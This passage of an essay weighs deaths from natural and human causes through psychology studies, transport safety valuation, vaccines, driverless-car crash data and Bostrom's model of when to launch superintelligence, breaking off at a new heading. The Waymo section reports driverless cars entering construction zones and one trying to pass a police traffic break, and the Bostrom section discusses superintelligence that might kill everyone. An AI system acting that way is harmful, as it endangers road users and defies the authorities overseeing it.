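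This reply seems right about what the objections prove. Suppose everyone knows for certain that a disease and a defective machine will each kill 1,000 people over the next ten years, at the same ages, with no chance of a larger disaster and nothing more to learn. None of the objections in this section would give a reason to treat the two tolls differently. Someone who still thought the machine's victims mattered more, or that its makers bore more responsibility, would need a moral argument, such as the argument that counting deaths misses some wrongs.

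In practice, though, some estimates can't be corrected in time to be useful. Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible in principle to list every way a reactor could fail, and one member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. A government that has to license a reactor before anyone knows the true risk must decide how cautious to be, and better calculations can't settle that. Regulators who limit a new technology to a fraction of the background death rate have the same difficulty, because they have to estimate the risk before they can compare it with the limit.

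Who caused the deaths can also affect how far to trust the numbers, because the people best placed to estimate a machine's danger are often those who make or promote it. The Atomic Energy Commission began the reactor study, and Boeing supplied much of what the FAA knew about MCAS. Lewis and colleagues examined an internal memorandum in which a member of Rasmussen's team set out two ways to handle quality control, either collecting only evidence that it was adequate or reporting the faults that inspectors had found. The team member recommended the honest approach of reporting the faults. The reviewers rejected an accusation of dishonesty against the team, but they strongly disapproved of its having considered collecting only favorable evidence.

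Manufacturers have an interest in understating how many people will die from failures of their products, and few people have a comparable interest in understating deaths from heart disease. It is therefore reasonable to allow for a larger error in a manufacturer's estimate than in a count of death certificates. This is a judgement about evidence, and it applies equally to a drug company's estimate of how many natural deaths its medicine will prevent.

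## Why people judge human-caused deaths as worse

If a heat wave and a carbon monoxide leak each kill 30 elderly people, most people say the leak is worse. Psychologists and economists have studied this reaction for over thirty years and still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

### Equal harm from different causes

The heat wave and the leak come from a questionnaire that Rudski, Osei and colleagues gave to 185 American students, reported in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011). It contained ten pairs of misfortunes described as equally harmful, one with a mostly natural cause and the other with a mostly artificial one. The students marked which event was worse, scarier, more dangerous and less fair, and which they would prefer. When the heat wave and the carbon monoxide leak each killed 30 people, 124 students called the leak worse, 16 the heat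 wave, and 42 neither. The students rated the artificial cause worse in seven of the ten pairs.

Lung cancer was an exception, as 83 students thought it worse when caused by inherited genes and only 28 when caused by smoking. More students were scared of lightning than of a fallen power line (127 against 27), but 86 preferred burns from lightning and only 28 preferred burns from the power line, so fear alone doesn't explain the preference for natural causes.

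The students all saw the leak and the heat wave together. Because the harm was set equal, they had little to judge but the cause, which may have led some of them to look for a difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would judge the two events differently if they heard of only one, as they usually do in the news.

Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, presented three of the same pairs to 301 adults in five American states with many natural disasters.

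| Equal injuries | Who answered | Artificial cause worse | Equally bad | Natural cause worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg: car accident or hiking | Students, 2011 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| | Adults, 2024 | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Burns: power line or lightning | Students, 2011 | 22% | 45% | 33% |
| | Adults, 2024 | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Food poisoning: fast food or organic restaurant | Students, 2011 | 26% | 52% | 21% |
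| | Adults, 2024 | 22% | 63% | 15% |

The adults' most common answer was "equally bad" for all three pairs. Those who did choose one as worse mostly chose the artificial cause, but for burns the students had leaned toward the natural cause. So the reaction exists but is far from universal, and it depends on the example.

The same adults guessed that about 61% of the world's deaths are natural. Rozin and colleagues put the true figure at about 92%, counting deaths from disease as natural. Comparing a technology's death toll with deaths from disease may therefore tell people something they don't know.

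Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, ran four experiments and found that people judged the same bad outcome, such as a given number of dead birds, more negatively when humans had caused it. People also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical risk information about each. Both are technologies, so this result is about feelings towards a particular hazard rather than about human causes in general. Siegrist and Sütterlin explain all the results by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by the feeling it arouses. In their data, feelings accounted for the whole effect on how people judged the outcomes. They conclude that the reaction biases decisions and makes it harder for the public to accept cost-benefit analysis.

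The difference between human-caused and natural harm seems to be smaller when money is involved. Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, asked people what they would pay to prevent or repair various threats to health and the environment. People offered more if the cause was human, but the effect was "not large". Across 16 issues, the average offers closely followed a simple rating of each threat's importance. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the sums expressed attitudes rather than prices.

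*The climate change beliefs fallacy* (Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who thought humans cause climate change judged the consequences of the 2017 hurricanes to be worse, and believed the storms had caused more suffering, than people who thought climate change was natural. The paper calls this a fallacy because the suffering depends on the damage, not on what caused the storm. That is correct about the suffering, but the study did not assign participants their beliefs, so those beliefs may not explain the difference in judgments. People who accept that humans are changing the climate may also follow the news differently, or may have formed that belief because hurricanes already seemed terrible to them.

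### Losing to a person or to chance

People answering a questionnaire have no money at stake. In *Social Risk Effects*, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2021) used a game played for money to test whether a loss caused by a person changes what people do next. They recruited 3,982 Americans online.

Two strangers each chose between two actions, called cautious and greedy here but labeled only with letters in the instructions. The cautious action paid $1. The greedy action paid $3, or nothing if both players chose it. A computer then drew a ball from an urn of 20 red and 80 green balls, and a red ball cancelled both players' payments. A greedy player could therefore end up with nothing because of either the other player's choice or chance. Everyone then played once more with a new stranger at the same odds.

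| Greedy players who had lost everything | Switched to the cautious action |
|---|---|
| To a human partner | 36.6% |
| To a red ball, when the partner was human | 19.4% |
| To a computer partner | 19.7% |
| To a red ball, when the partner was a computer | 20.1% |

The computer partner was greedy 40% of the time, about as often as people were, but losing to it had no more effect than losing to the urn. People were also less willing to be greedy with a human partner (41.5% against 50.0%). The experiment was large, but its main comparison involved few people, since the odds imply that only about 135 players lost to a human partner alone and about 50 to a red ball alone.

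Switching looks like an error, because the odds hadn't changed and the greedy action paid more on average:

- Greedy: 80% chance of a green ball × 60% chance of a cautious partner × $3 = $1.44.
- Cautious: 80% chance of a green ball × $1 = $0.80.

A player who switched gave up 64 cents on average, but the new partner gained 96 cents, because a greedy partner would now receive $3 instead of nothing. The pair therefore did better overall. Some players may have switched because they regretted having cost another person money, which they could not do when playing with a computer. Players also had a little more reason to doubt the 40% odds with people, since that figure came from a previous experiment, while the computer was programmed to follow it.

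In a later experiment with 3,031 people, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, varied whether players learned why they had lost. Of those who learned that the players' own choices were to blame, 45% switched to the cautious action, compared with 24% of those who learned that it was chance. Among players in the same two situations who never learned the cause, 32% and 33% switched, respectively. Tracing the loss to people led to fewer losses afterwards. A stronger reaction to human causes can therefore be useful, because people can change what they do but not what happens by chance.

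### Betrayal by things meant to protect

Some human-caused deaths seem to upset people more than others. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who study consumer decisions, published experiments on products that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes one in which people chose between two identical cars with different air bags. With one air bag, the driver had a 2% risk of dying in a serious accident. With the other, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the air bag would kill the driver by inflating with too much force.

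Koehler and Gershoff found that people tended to choose a less protective air bag over one that could itself cause a death. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die with the first air bag and 101 with the second, including one killed by the air bag. Choosing the first meant accepting 99 more deaths to avoid that one, a tendency Koehler and Gershoff called betrayal aversion. They also found that people feel more betrayed when the person responsible had a duty to protect, so treason by an army officer seems a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor.

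In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff report five later studies that found ways to weaken the reaction. More people chose the safer product when the product's failure was an omission rather than an action, when they saw pictures that conveyed the size of the risks, and when they were choosing for somebody else. The last result is a problem for the view that the preference is reasonable, because if the 2% air bag were the better choice, people should want it for others too.

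Vaccines raise the same problem, because they can very occasionally cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey of 888 Americans in March 2021. Over a third were averse to betrayal, which reduced vaccine acceptance by 8 to 26%, depending on the kind of betrayal.

Economists study betrayal by people rather than products. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues asked people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a gamble. People were less willing to gamble when another person decided the outcome than when chance did, although the odds and payments were the same. Individuals vary a lot around these averages. When Aimone and colleagues tested 56 students, 45% demanded better odds from a person than from chance, 23% demanded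 the same odds, and 32% demanded better odds from chance. The average difference was only about four percentage points.

Betrayal aversion may also help a group. Aimone and Houser (2011) found that people return trust more often in groups that include betrayal-averse members. This is probably because knowing that betrayal hurts makes people less willing to betray others.

### What people say they would pay

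Governments that put a money value on preventing a death have to decide whether that value should depend on the cause. *Annexe 4* (2020), part of a study for the British government, reviews 32 articles on how people's willingness to pay depends on the kind of death. The reviewers did not weigh the quality of each article.

Many people would pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a death on the road. But in one study the difference disappeared if the cancer would come ten years later, or if the illness before death was equally long in both cases. That suggests people would pay the extra to avoid the suffering, which is a real loss to the victim whoever caused the cancer. In another study, people valued preventing a death in a public fire more than five times as highly as preventing a drowning, but the gap nearly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how likely people thought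 each death was.

How much people will pay to prevent a death depends more clearly on who is responsible for it than on whether the victims could control the risk. People offer more to prevent road deaths that somebody else causes, and less to prevent deaths for which the victims are partly to blame. One study suggested a premium of 50% for accidents on the London Underground, because passengers can do little about their own safety, but at least three others found that control made no significant difference.

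Few studies compare natural deaths with human-caused ones directly. One Japanese study, cited in a review, covered accidents, cancer and heart disease and found no strong reason to value deaths from them differently. In 2009 the American economist Kip Viscusi surveyed a nationally representative sample and found that people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death. The survey can't isolate the effect of malice. If malice made terrorism deaths worse, one would expect people to value preventing them well above preventing traffic deaths too. But most people face a greater personal risk on the road, which may have raised their answers about traffic.

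All these answers are unreliable as prices. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe the 1982 survey of 1,103 people that helped to set Britain's value for road deaths. Excluding people who would pay nothing, over a third offered the same amount for a small cut in their yearly risk of death as for a larger one, for example, as much for a cut of 2 in 100,000 as for one of 5 in 100,000. This supports Kahneman and colleagues' view that people are expressing how much they care about a danger.

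### What governments pay

The survey results suggested a value of about £890,000 per death prevented. The government's adviser recommended £500,000, partly because the higher figure would have given safety more weight relative to faster journeys when deciding which roads to build. Officials adopted the lower figure in 1988.

A minister told Parliament in 2003 that a single value for preventing a death applied to all surface transport, including rail (Hansard, 2003). The rail industry's safety board later considered whether to set its own. After looking at the evidence and the ethics, it chose the road figure, then about £1.4 million, for a passenger who dies in an accident while behaving responsibly, as *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)* explains (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010).

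In guidance published in 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive applied a premium to cancer deaths, using twice the ordinary value. Doubling the £1.83 million in use in 2016 gives £3.66 million, still less than half of what the Sellafield effluent plant cost per death prevented over 30 years. Radiation-induced cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so the doubling is also hard to justify for them if the premium disappears after ten years.

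### Wolff on rail and road

Britain spent far more per death prevented on rail than on road, although the official value of preventing a death was the same for both. The main example is the Train Protection and Warning System, which stops trains that pass a red signal. The government required it in 1999, and estimates of its cost ran to £10 million or more for each death it would prevent. That October, two trains collided near Paddington station in London after one passed a red signal, and 31 people died. Some people then called for an even more expensive system, but Prospect's *Crooked thinking over rail safety* (1999) argued that the crash should not distort spending priorities.

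According to RSSB's *Railway safety and the ethics of the tolerability of risk*, the public regarded trains as safe but still seemed to demand large investments to make them safer. The railway industry commissioned the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff to investigate this puzzle.

Passengers killed in train accidents get the attention, but they are probably under 3% of railway deaths, according to Wolff's *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* About two-thirds of the deaths are suicides, and most of the rest are trespassers. Wolff suspects that the industry will spend much more to protect passengers, staff and child trespassers than to protect adult trespassers, though it has no official policy of doing so. He defends this by comparing railways to parents, who spend more on their children's safety than on their own, partly because they are responsible for them. A railway is likewise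 specially responsible for its passengers and staff, and only partly responsible for an adult who climbs a fence, so it can spend more on passengers without implying that their lives are worth more.

Two surveys in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) found that people placed a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a railway failure than on preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsibility. The gap was smaller if the irresponsible person was a child. People did not value preventing a death significantly more if it was one of many in the same accident, so a special horror of large crashes can't easily explain spending on rail safety.

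Wolff's argument explains well why a railway should put its passengers before trespassers. It is weaker at justifying spending more to prevent a rail death than a road death, because a pedestrian killed by a speeding driver is as blameless as a train passenger. Who pays also matters. A private railway may owe its own customers protection first, but a transport minister has to share limited taxpayers' money among all travellers, and could protect several road users for the cost of protecting one rail passenger.

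In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff (2006) argues that analysts can't show that society's spending on safety is irrational if their calculations leave out the cause of the hazard. He wants them to keep the calculations but include cause as a separate variable.

Wolff compares an asteroid with a power station to show what effect that variable might have. One official estimate put the chance of an asteroid collision that would kill 1.5 billion people at 1 in 250,000 a year, which is equivalent to 6,000 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $2 million, preventing the collision would be worth $12 billion a year. At the time, the United States spent $3.9 million a year on tracking large objects in space, or about $650 for each expected death. Wolff then imagines a new kind of nuclear power with the same chance of killing the same number of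 people, and doubts that anyone would be so relaxed about it. One reason he suggests is that nobody has to build the power station, and another is that it earns money that could pay for safety.

These are good reasons to refuse to build the station or to make its owners pay for precautions, but not to spend so little on asteroids, because 6,000 expected deaths a year are just as great a loss whether the station or an asteroid causes them.

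### A bias or an answer to a different question

Siegrist and Sütterlin think people misjudge the outcome because of how they feel about its cause. Others think people are mostly judging something else, such as who is to blame, whom they can trust or what will happen next. These things can still differ when a study sets the two death tolls equal. For example, the maker of a faulty heater may have been careless, and a leak from one heater may mean more deaths to come.

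The evidence for a bias is strongest where people got the outcome itself wrong or chose something worse for themselves. One example is the beliefs about suffering in the 2017 hurricanes, unless other differences between the two groups explain them. Another is that 144 of Rudski's students thought carbon monoxide more dangerous than a heat wave and only 10 thought the reverse, although heat kills far more people (the European heat wave of 2003 killed tens of thousands). The air bag choices are the clearest case, because a driver who refuses the safer air bag doubles their own risk of dying without making anyone more trustworthy.

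Sunstein had argued that moral rules of thumb can lead to mistakes. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagree in their reply, *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, and suggest that it may be reasonable to avoid products that could betray us. One possible defence is that if customers were indifferent to deaths caused by safety products, makers would have less reason to be careful. But customers could support strict penalties for makers and still buy the safer air bag.

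Other results suggest that people are judging blame rather than how bad the death is. *The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure* (2015) reports an experiment in which 270 people judged environmental risks with natural or human causes. Human causes made people see more moral blame, feel more outrage and want to act against those responsible. The cause had less effect on how they judged the consequences. Similarly, in the lung cancer pair, students thought the artificial cause less bad when the victim had chosen to smoke. In the railway surveys, people also cared whether the victim or the system was at fault.

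People also see natural hazards as harder to prevent. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, 68 people judged natural hazards to be far less avoidable than technological ones. Someone who thinks deaths in a heat wave couldn't have been prevented may call deaths from a leak worse because they could have been. That is a sensible use of "worse", but heat-wave deaths are often preventable, because cool rooms and regular visits can save many old people.

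Participants may not accept that the harms are equal. Rozin and colleagues cite evidence that most Americans don't believe researchers who tell them that a natural and an artificial product are identical. Someone who thinks that carbon monoxide victims suffer more, or that the leak will recur, can call those deaths worse without being inconsistent.

Siegrist and Sütterlin found that feelings explain the reaction, but this can't settle the matter. People who blame a careless company are normally angry with it, so under both accounts we would expect feelings and judgements to go together. The Heidelberg game is also ambiguous, because switching left the player worse off but helped the next partner.

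Both accounts probably explain some of the results. People who call a death "worse" in a questionnaire may mean that it is a greater loss, a greater wrong or a stronger warning, and many seem to mean a greater wrong. That does not justify the beliefs about suffering or the choice of air bag.

### An experiment to separate them

A better experiment would give each participant only one story and ask separately about the victims' loss and the maker's conduct. One group would read about 30 people who died in a heat wave. Another would read about 30 people of the same ages who died from carbon monoxide because a heater maker had ignored a fault. A third group would read the heater story, except that the maker had taken every reasonable care, no inspector could have found the fault, and engineers had since scrapped every heater of that type. All three stories would say that the victims died in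 their sleep, and participants would say whether they believed that.

| Question | Leak compared with the heat wave | If people misjudge the outcome | If people are judging something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the victims lose? | Careless company | Leak rated worse | No difference |
| How badly did anyone behave? | Careless company | Leak rated worse | Leak rated worse |
| How bad was the event overall? | Blameless company, heaters scrapped | Leak rated worse | No difference |

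The question about conduct would mainly check that people had read the story, and only the other two questions could distinguish between the two accounts. If the careless company made people think the victims had lost more, blame would be distorting their view of the loss, as Hoogendoorn and colleagues suspected with the hurricanes. If the leak still seemed worse overall when nobody was to blame and it couldn't happen again, the most likely explanation would be a plain dislike of artificial causes.

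Even then, people might have a reason the story had not removed, such as a belief that heater companies can't be trusted. The researchers could test this by adding a group who read that carbon monoxide from a natural seep had killed the 30 people. If people rated the seep about the same as the heat wave, the human origin would matter. If they rated it about the same as the leak, the students in 2011 may just have been afraid of carbon monoxide.

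## When the technology could prevent natural deaths

Recalling the faulty heaters wouldn't change how many people die in a heat wave, so the two risks aren't part of the same decision. But in medicine, a single decision often affects both natural and human-caused risks. For example, surgery may kill a patient whom the disease would otherwise have killed later.

### An operation and a vaccine

Suppose a patient with heart disease can expect to live 4 more years without an operation and 12 more if an operation succeeds, and that 5% of patients die on the table. (The numbers for the operation and the vaccine are invented.)

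- No operation: 4 years.
- Operation: 95% × 12 years = 11.4 years.

The operation gives the longer life expectancy if the chance of dying in it is below 1 − 4/12, or about 67%. A patient can use this break-even risk only to judge whether operating is better than never operating, and only if all that matters is the expected number of years. A surgeon who lost 60% of patients would still be under the limit, but it would be absurd to choose that surgeon if another available surgeon lost 5%.

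The patient could also wait for a safer technique, but might die in the meantime. A patient with a life expectancy of 4 years without the operation has about a 22% chance of dying within a year, if the risk is constant. If the new technique will cut the operation's death rate from 5% to 1% in a year's time, waiting lowers the patient's expected survival from 11.4 years to 10.1. If it will cut the death rate from 30% to 10%, waiting raises expected survival from 8.4 years to 9.3.

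A vaccine differs because most of the people it kills would not have died of the disease. Imagine a disease that would kill 2,000 of a country's 10 million people, and a vaccine that prevents 95% of those deaths but kills one person in a million.

| | Nobody vaccinated | Everybody vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Deaths from the vaccine | 0 | 10 |
| **All deaths** | **2,000** | **110** |

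"The disease kills far more people than the vaccine" is a good argument here, because vaccination cuts deaths from the disease from 2,000 to 100. The vaccine kills ten people who would almost certainly have survived without it, since each had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying from the disease. Most people accept this because nobody knows beforehand who the ten will be, and vaccination cuts each person's risk of dying from either the disease or the vaccine from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 91,000. Anyone who disagrees can usually refuse the vaccine.

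Vaccinating everybody can still be a bad decision even if, by the totals in the table, it would prevent far more deaths than it causes. Suppose half the population is under 50, and only 2 of the 2,000 deaths from the disease would be in that half. Vaccinating the younger half would prevent about two deaths and cause five. The country should therefore vaccinate only the older half, unless vaccinating younger people also protects older people by slowing the spread of the disease.

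### Driverless cars

Driverless cars pose a similar choice, except that human error causes most of the deaths they might prevent. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and a medical examiner would class nearly all of those deaths as accidents.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the cities where it operates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

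| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hurt | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Someone seriously hurt or killed | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records, weighted towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also adjusted for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

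Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate result on deaths. Americans suffer about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and chance could easily make that one or six. The human figures also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this problem by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than newer human-driven cars, so the age of the cars made little difference.

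A company has an interest in these results, so independent ones are valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result for all the crashes counted ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

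Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and neither the company's figures nor its critics' complaints settle what to do about them. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways because it found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to get past a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country, although it says nobody was hurt (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

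A car can have a low average crash rate and still have a dangerous fault, as the Pinto's fuel tank showed. The regulator also had more than two options, including limiting the cars to city streets while the company fixed the fault. That was probably the right choice, but if the cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, it puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will now make the same journeys with human drivers. Nobody has data from enough freeway miles to know how large that added risk is.

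### How much safer than a human driver

In three studies with 4,566 people, reported in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that consumers want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, possibly safer than is realistic. If every death counts the same, one might expect people to accept the cars as soon as they kill slightly fewer people than human drivers do. The researchers attribute the higher demand to two biases, which are that people distrust a decision more when an algorithm makes it and that most people think they drive better than average.

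Most drivers can be right to hold the second belief. Suppose nine out of ten drivers crash once in their lives, and the tenth, who drinks, crashes 11 times. The average is two crashes, so nine out of ten drivers are better than average. A driverless car that crashed 1.8 times over the same period would crash 10% less often than the average driver but 80% more often than the careful ones. A careful driver has good reason to refuse it, though everyone would be better off if the drinker bought one.

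The belief is a poor reason to keep driverless taxis off the road, because passengers are often not choosing between the taxi and driving themselves. It's also a poor reason for other road users to object, since they can't choose who drives towards them.

Another argument for deploying early is that people die during the wait for a nearly perfect car. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which deploying a car slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. A simplified example shows why. Suppose driverless cars could take over all American driving at once. Today's version would kill 10% fewer people than human drivers do, and a version available in ten years would kill 90% fewer.

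- Deploy now and upgrade in year 10: 4,000 lives saved a year for ten years, or 40,000 more than by waiting.
- Deploy now, but a backlash delays the better car: every year of delay costs 36,000 − 4,000 = 32,000 lives.

A backlash that delayed the better car by more than 15 months would cancel the gain. The case for deploying early therefore depends on how the public will react to the first deaths, so companies have reason to take people's demands seriously even when those demands are biased.

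Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the transport news site Streetsblog USA, objects that human drivers are too low a standard. Drivers die at ten times the rate of people on public transport, so a city that wants fewer deaths could spend more on buses and trains. Waymo replies that its cars are privately funded and don't take money from other safety measures. That answers the point about budgets, but passengers may still leave buses for taxis. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers and 5% as many serious ones. Because these figures don't compare its cars with buses, they don't show whether a person who gives up the bus becomes safer.

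### Bostrom's argument about superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, applies the surgical example to all of humanity in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He is answering writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building it would almost certainly kill everyone and that governments should ban it.

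Bostrom accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure both. He therefore compares building it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a needless risk.

His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. It counts only people who are already alive, and it uses two life expectancies:

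- **Without superintelligence: 40 years.** Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left.
- **After a successful launch: 1,400 years.** In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine kept everyone at that level for good, the average remaining life would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

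Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, and launching raises it when:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a risk of 97%, the average person could expect 3% × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than now. That average combines a 97% chance of dying immediately with a 3% chance of living for many centuries.

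The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. At 45 years, it would be about 11%. Bostrom also accounts for quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, 60 years of it would be worth 120 ordinary years, and the break-even risk would rise from 33% to 67%.

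Readers quickly objected that no sane person would accept a 97% chance of extinction. Bostrom replied online that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model. He said that 97% is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that the model leaves out much that matters, including who gains and who loses. The 67% break-even risk of the heart operation differs in the same way from the risk a patient should accept. But Bostrom caused some of the misunderstanding himself, because he wrote in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

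### Waiting for safer AI

Besides launching superintelligence now or never, people could delay it while researchers make it safer, as the heart patient might wait for a better technique. In Bostrom's next model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people still die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year.

Each year of waiting therefore lowers the chance that everyone dies, but some people miss the launch. It is worth waiting as long as the gain outweighs the loss. When one works this out, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

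(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m₁* is the rate after it (about 0.0007), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. Some results from this formula are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
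| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast. In most cases they last less than a decade.

The death rate in this model is too high for the near future. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The average person does have about 40 years left, but the model spreads deaths evenly over those years, although most come near the end. With the real death rate of about 0.75% a year, and a risk that falls by 5% a year, it would be worth waiting as long as the risk was above about 12%, rather than the model's 32%. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so this correction matters most for the first few years of waiting,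 which are also the years people have to decide about now.

Bostrom's other models add complications, most of which move the launch date by a few years:

- Caring less about the distant future favours waiting, because the extra centuries count for less. If life after the launch would be much better, though, impatience favours going sooner.
- Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom allows for this by counting each extra year as worth a little less than the one before. If one applies his adjustment to the simple model, treating each lifespan as certain, the 97% falls to about 93% and the 33% to about 26%.
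- Safety work may go fastest once a system exists that researchers can study, so a pause is worth most at that point. In many cases the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.
- Tests can show when to stop waiting. In Bostrom's model a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it passes five tests in a row about a third of the time. A system with an 80% chance would almost never do so. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't easily tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

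He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then be ready to pause before using it fully. He adds that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Doubts about the extra years

Many people doubt that AI could make anyone live for 1,400 years, but the simple model still gives a high break-even risk if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has a one in ten chance of leading to such long lives, and otherwise life expectancy stays at 40. The average is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. Most of this average comes from the small chance of a very long life, just as most of the expected harm from a fat-tailed risk comes from rare disasters, so anyone who distrusts such sums when they predict catastrophe should distrust this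 one too.

A better objection is that AI weaker than superintelligence, or ordinary medical research, might also extend lives, so that fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer delay, perhaps of decades, and models a sudden fall in death rates. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so readers can't tell how much of the benefit depends on launching superintelligence.

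Some people would not want the extra centuries. Bostrom describes one version of this view, the "full cup" view, that a person gains little from living past about 70. He thinks it confuses age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the years they have left, but much weaker evidence about the value of the thousandth year. If a person thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, their break-even risk is 50%.

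### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large differences between people, as it did with the vaccine. The simple model gives these break-even risks for people in a rich country:

| Age now | Years left without a launch | Break-even risk if a launch adds 20 years | Break-even risk if it brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 22% | 95% |
| 40 | 42 | 32% | 97% |
| 80 | 9 | 69% | 99% |

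Suppose the launch would add 20 years to each person's life if it succeeds, but carries a 50% risk of death. The 80-year-old's life expectancy rises from 9 years to 14.5, and the child's falls from 70 to 45. Averaging the two would not remove the conflict between their interests.

Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch of the technology, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off therefore has a reason to launch sooner. He accepts that a grandmother may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but young people also care about their parents, and he thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out.

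He sets aside whether everyone would receive the treatments, which seems the more serious problem. If only one person in ten did, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%, the same as when there was a one in ten chance for everyone. But nine people in ten would run a 77% risk of death for no extra years. Hansson's rule that a system of risks must benefit each person exposed to it would forbid this, even though the average life expectancy is no lower.

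### Everyone dying at once

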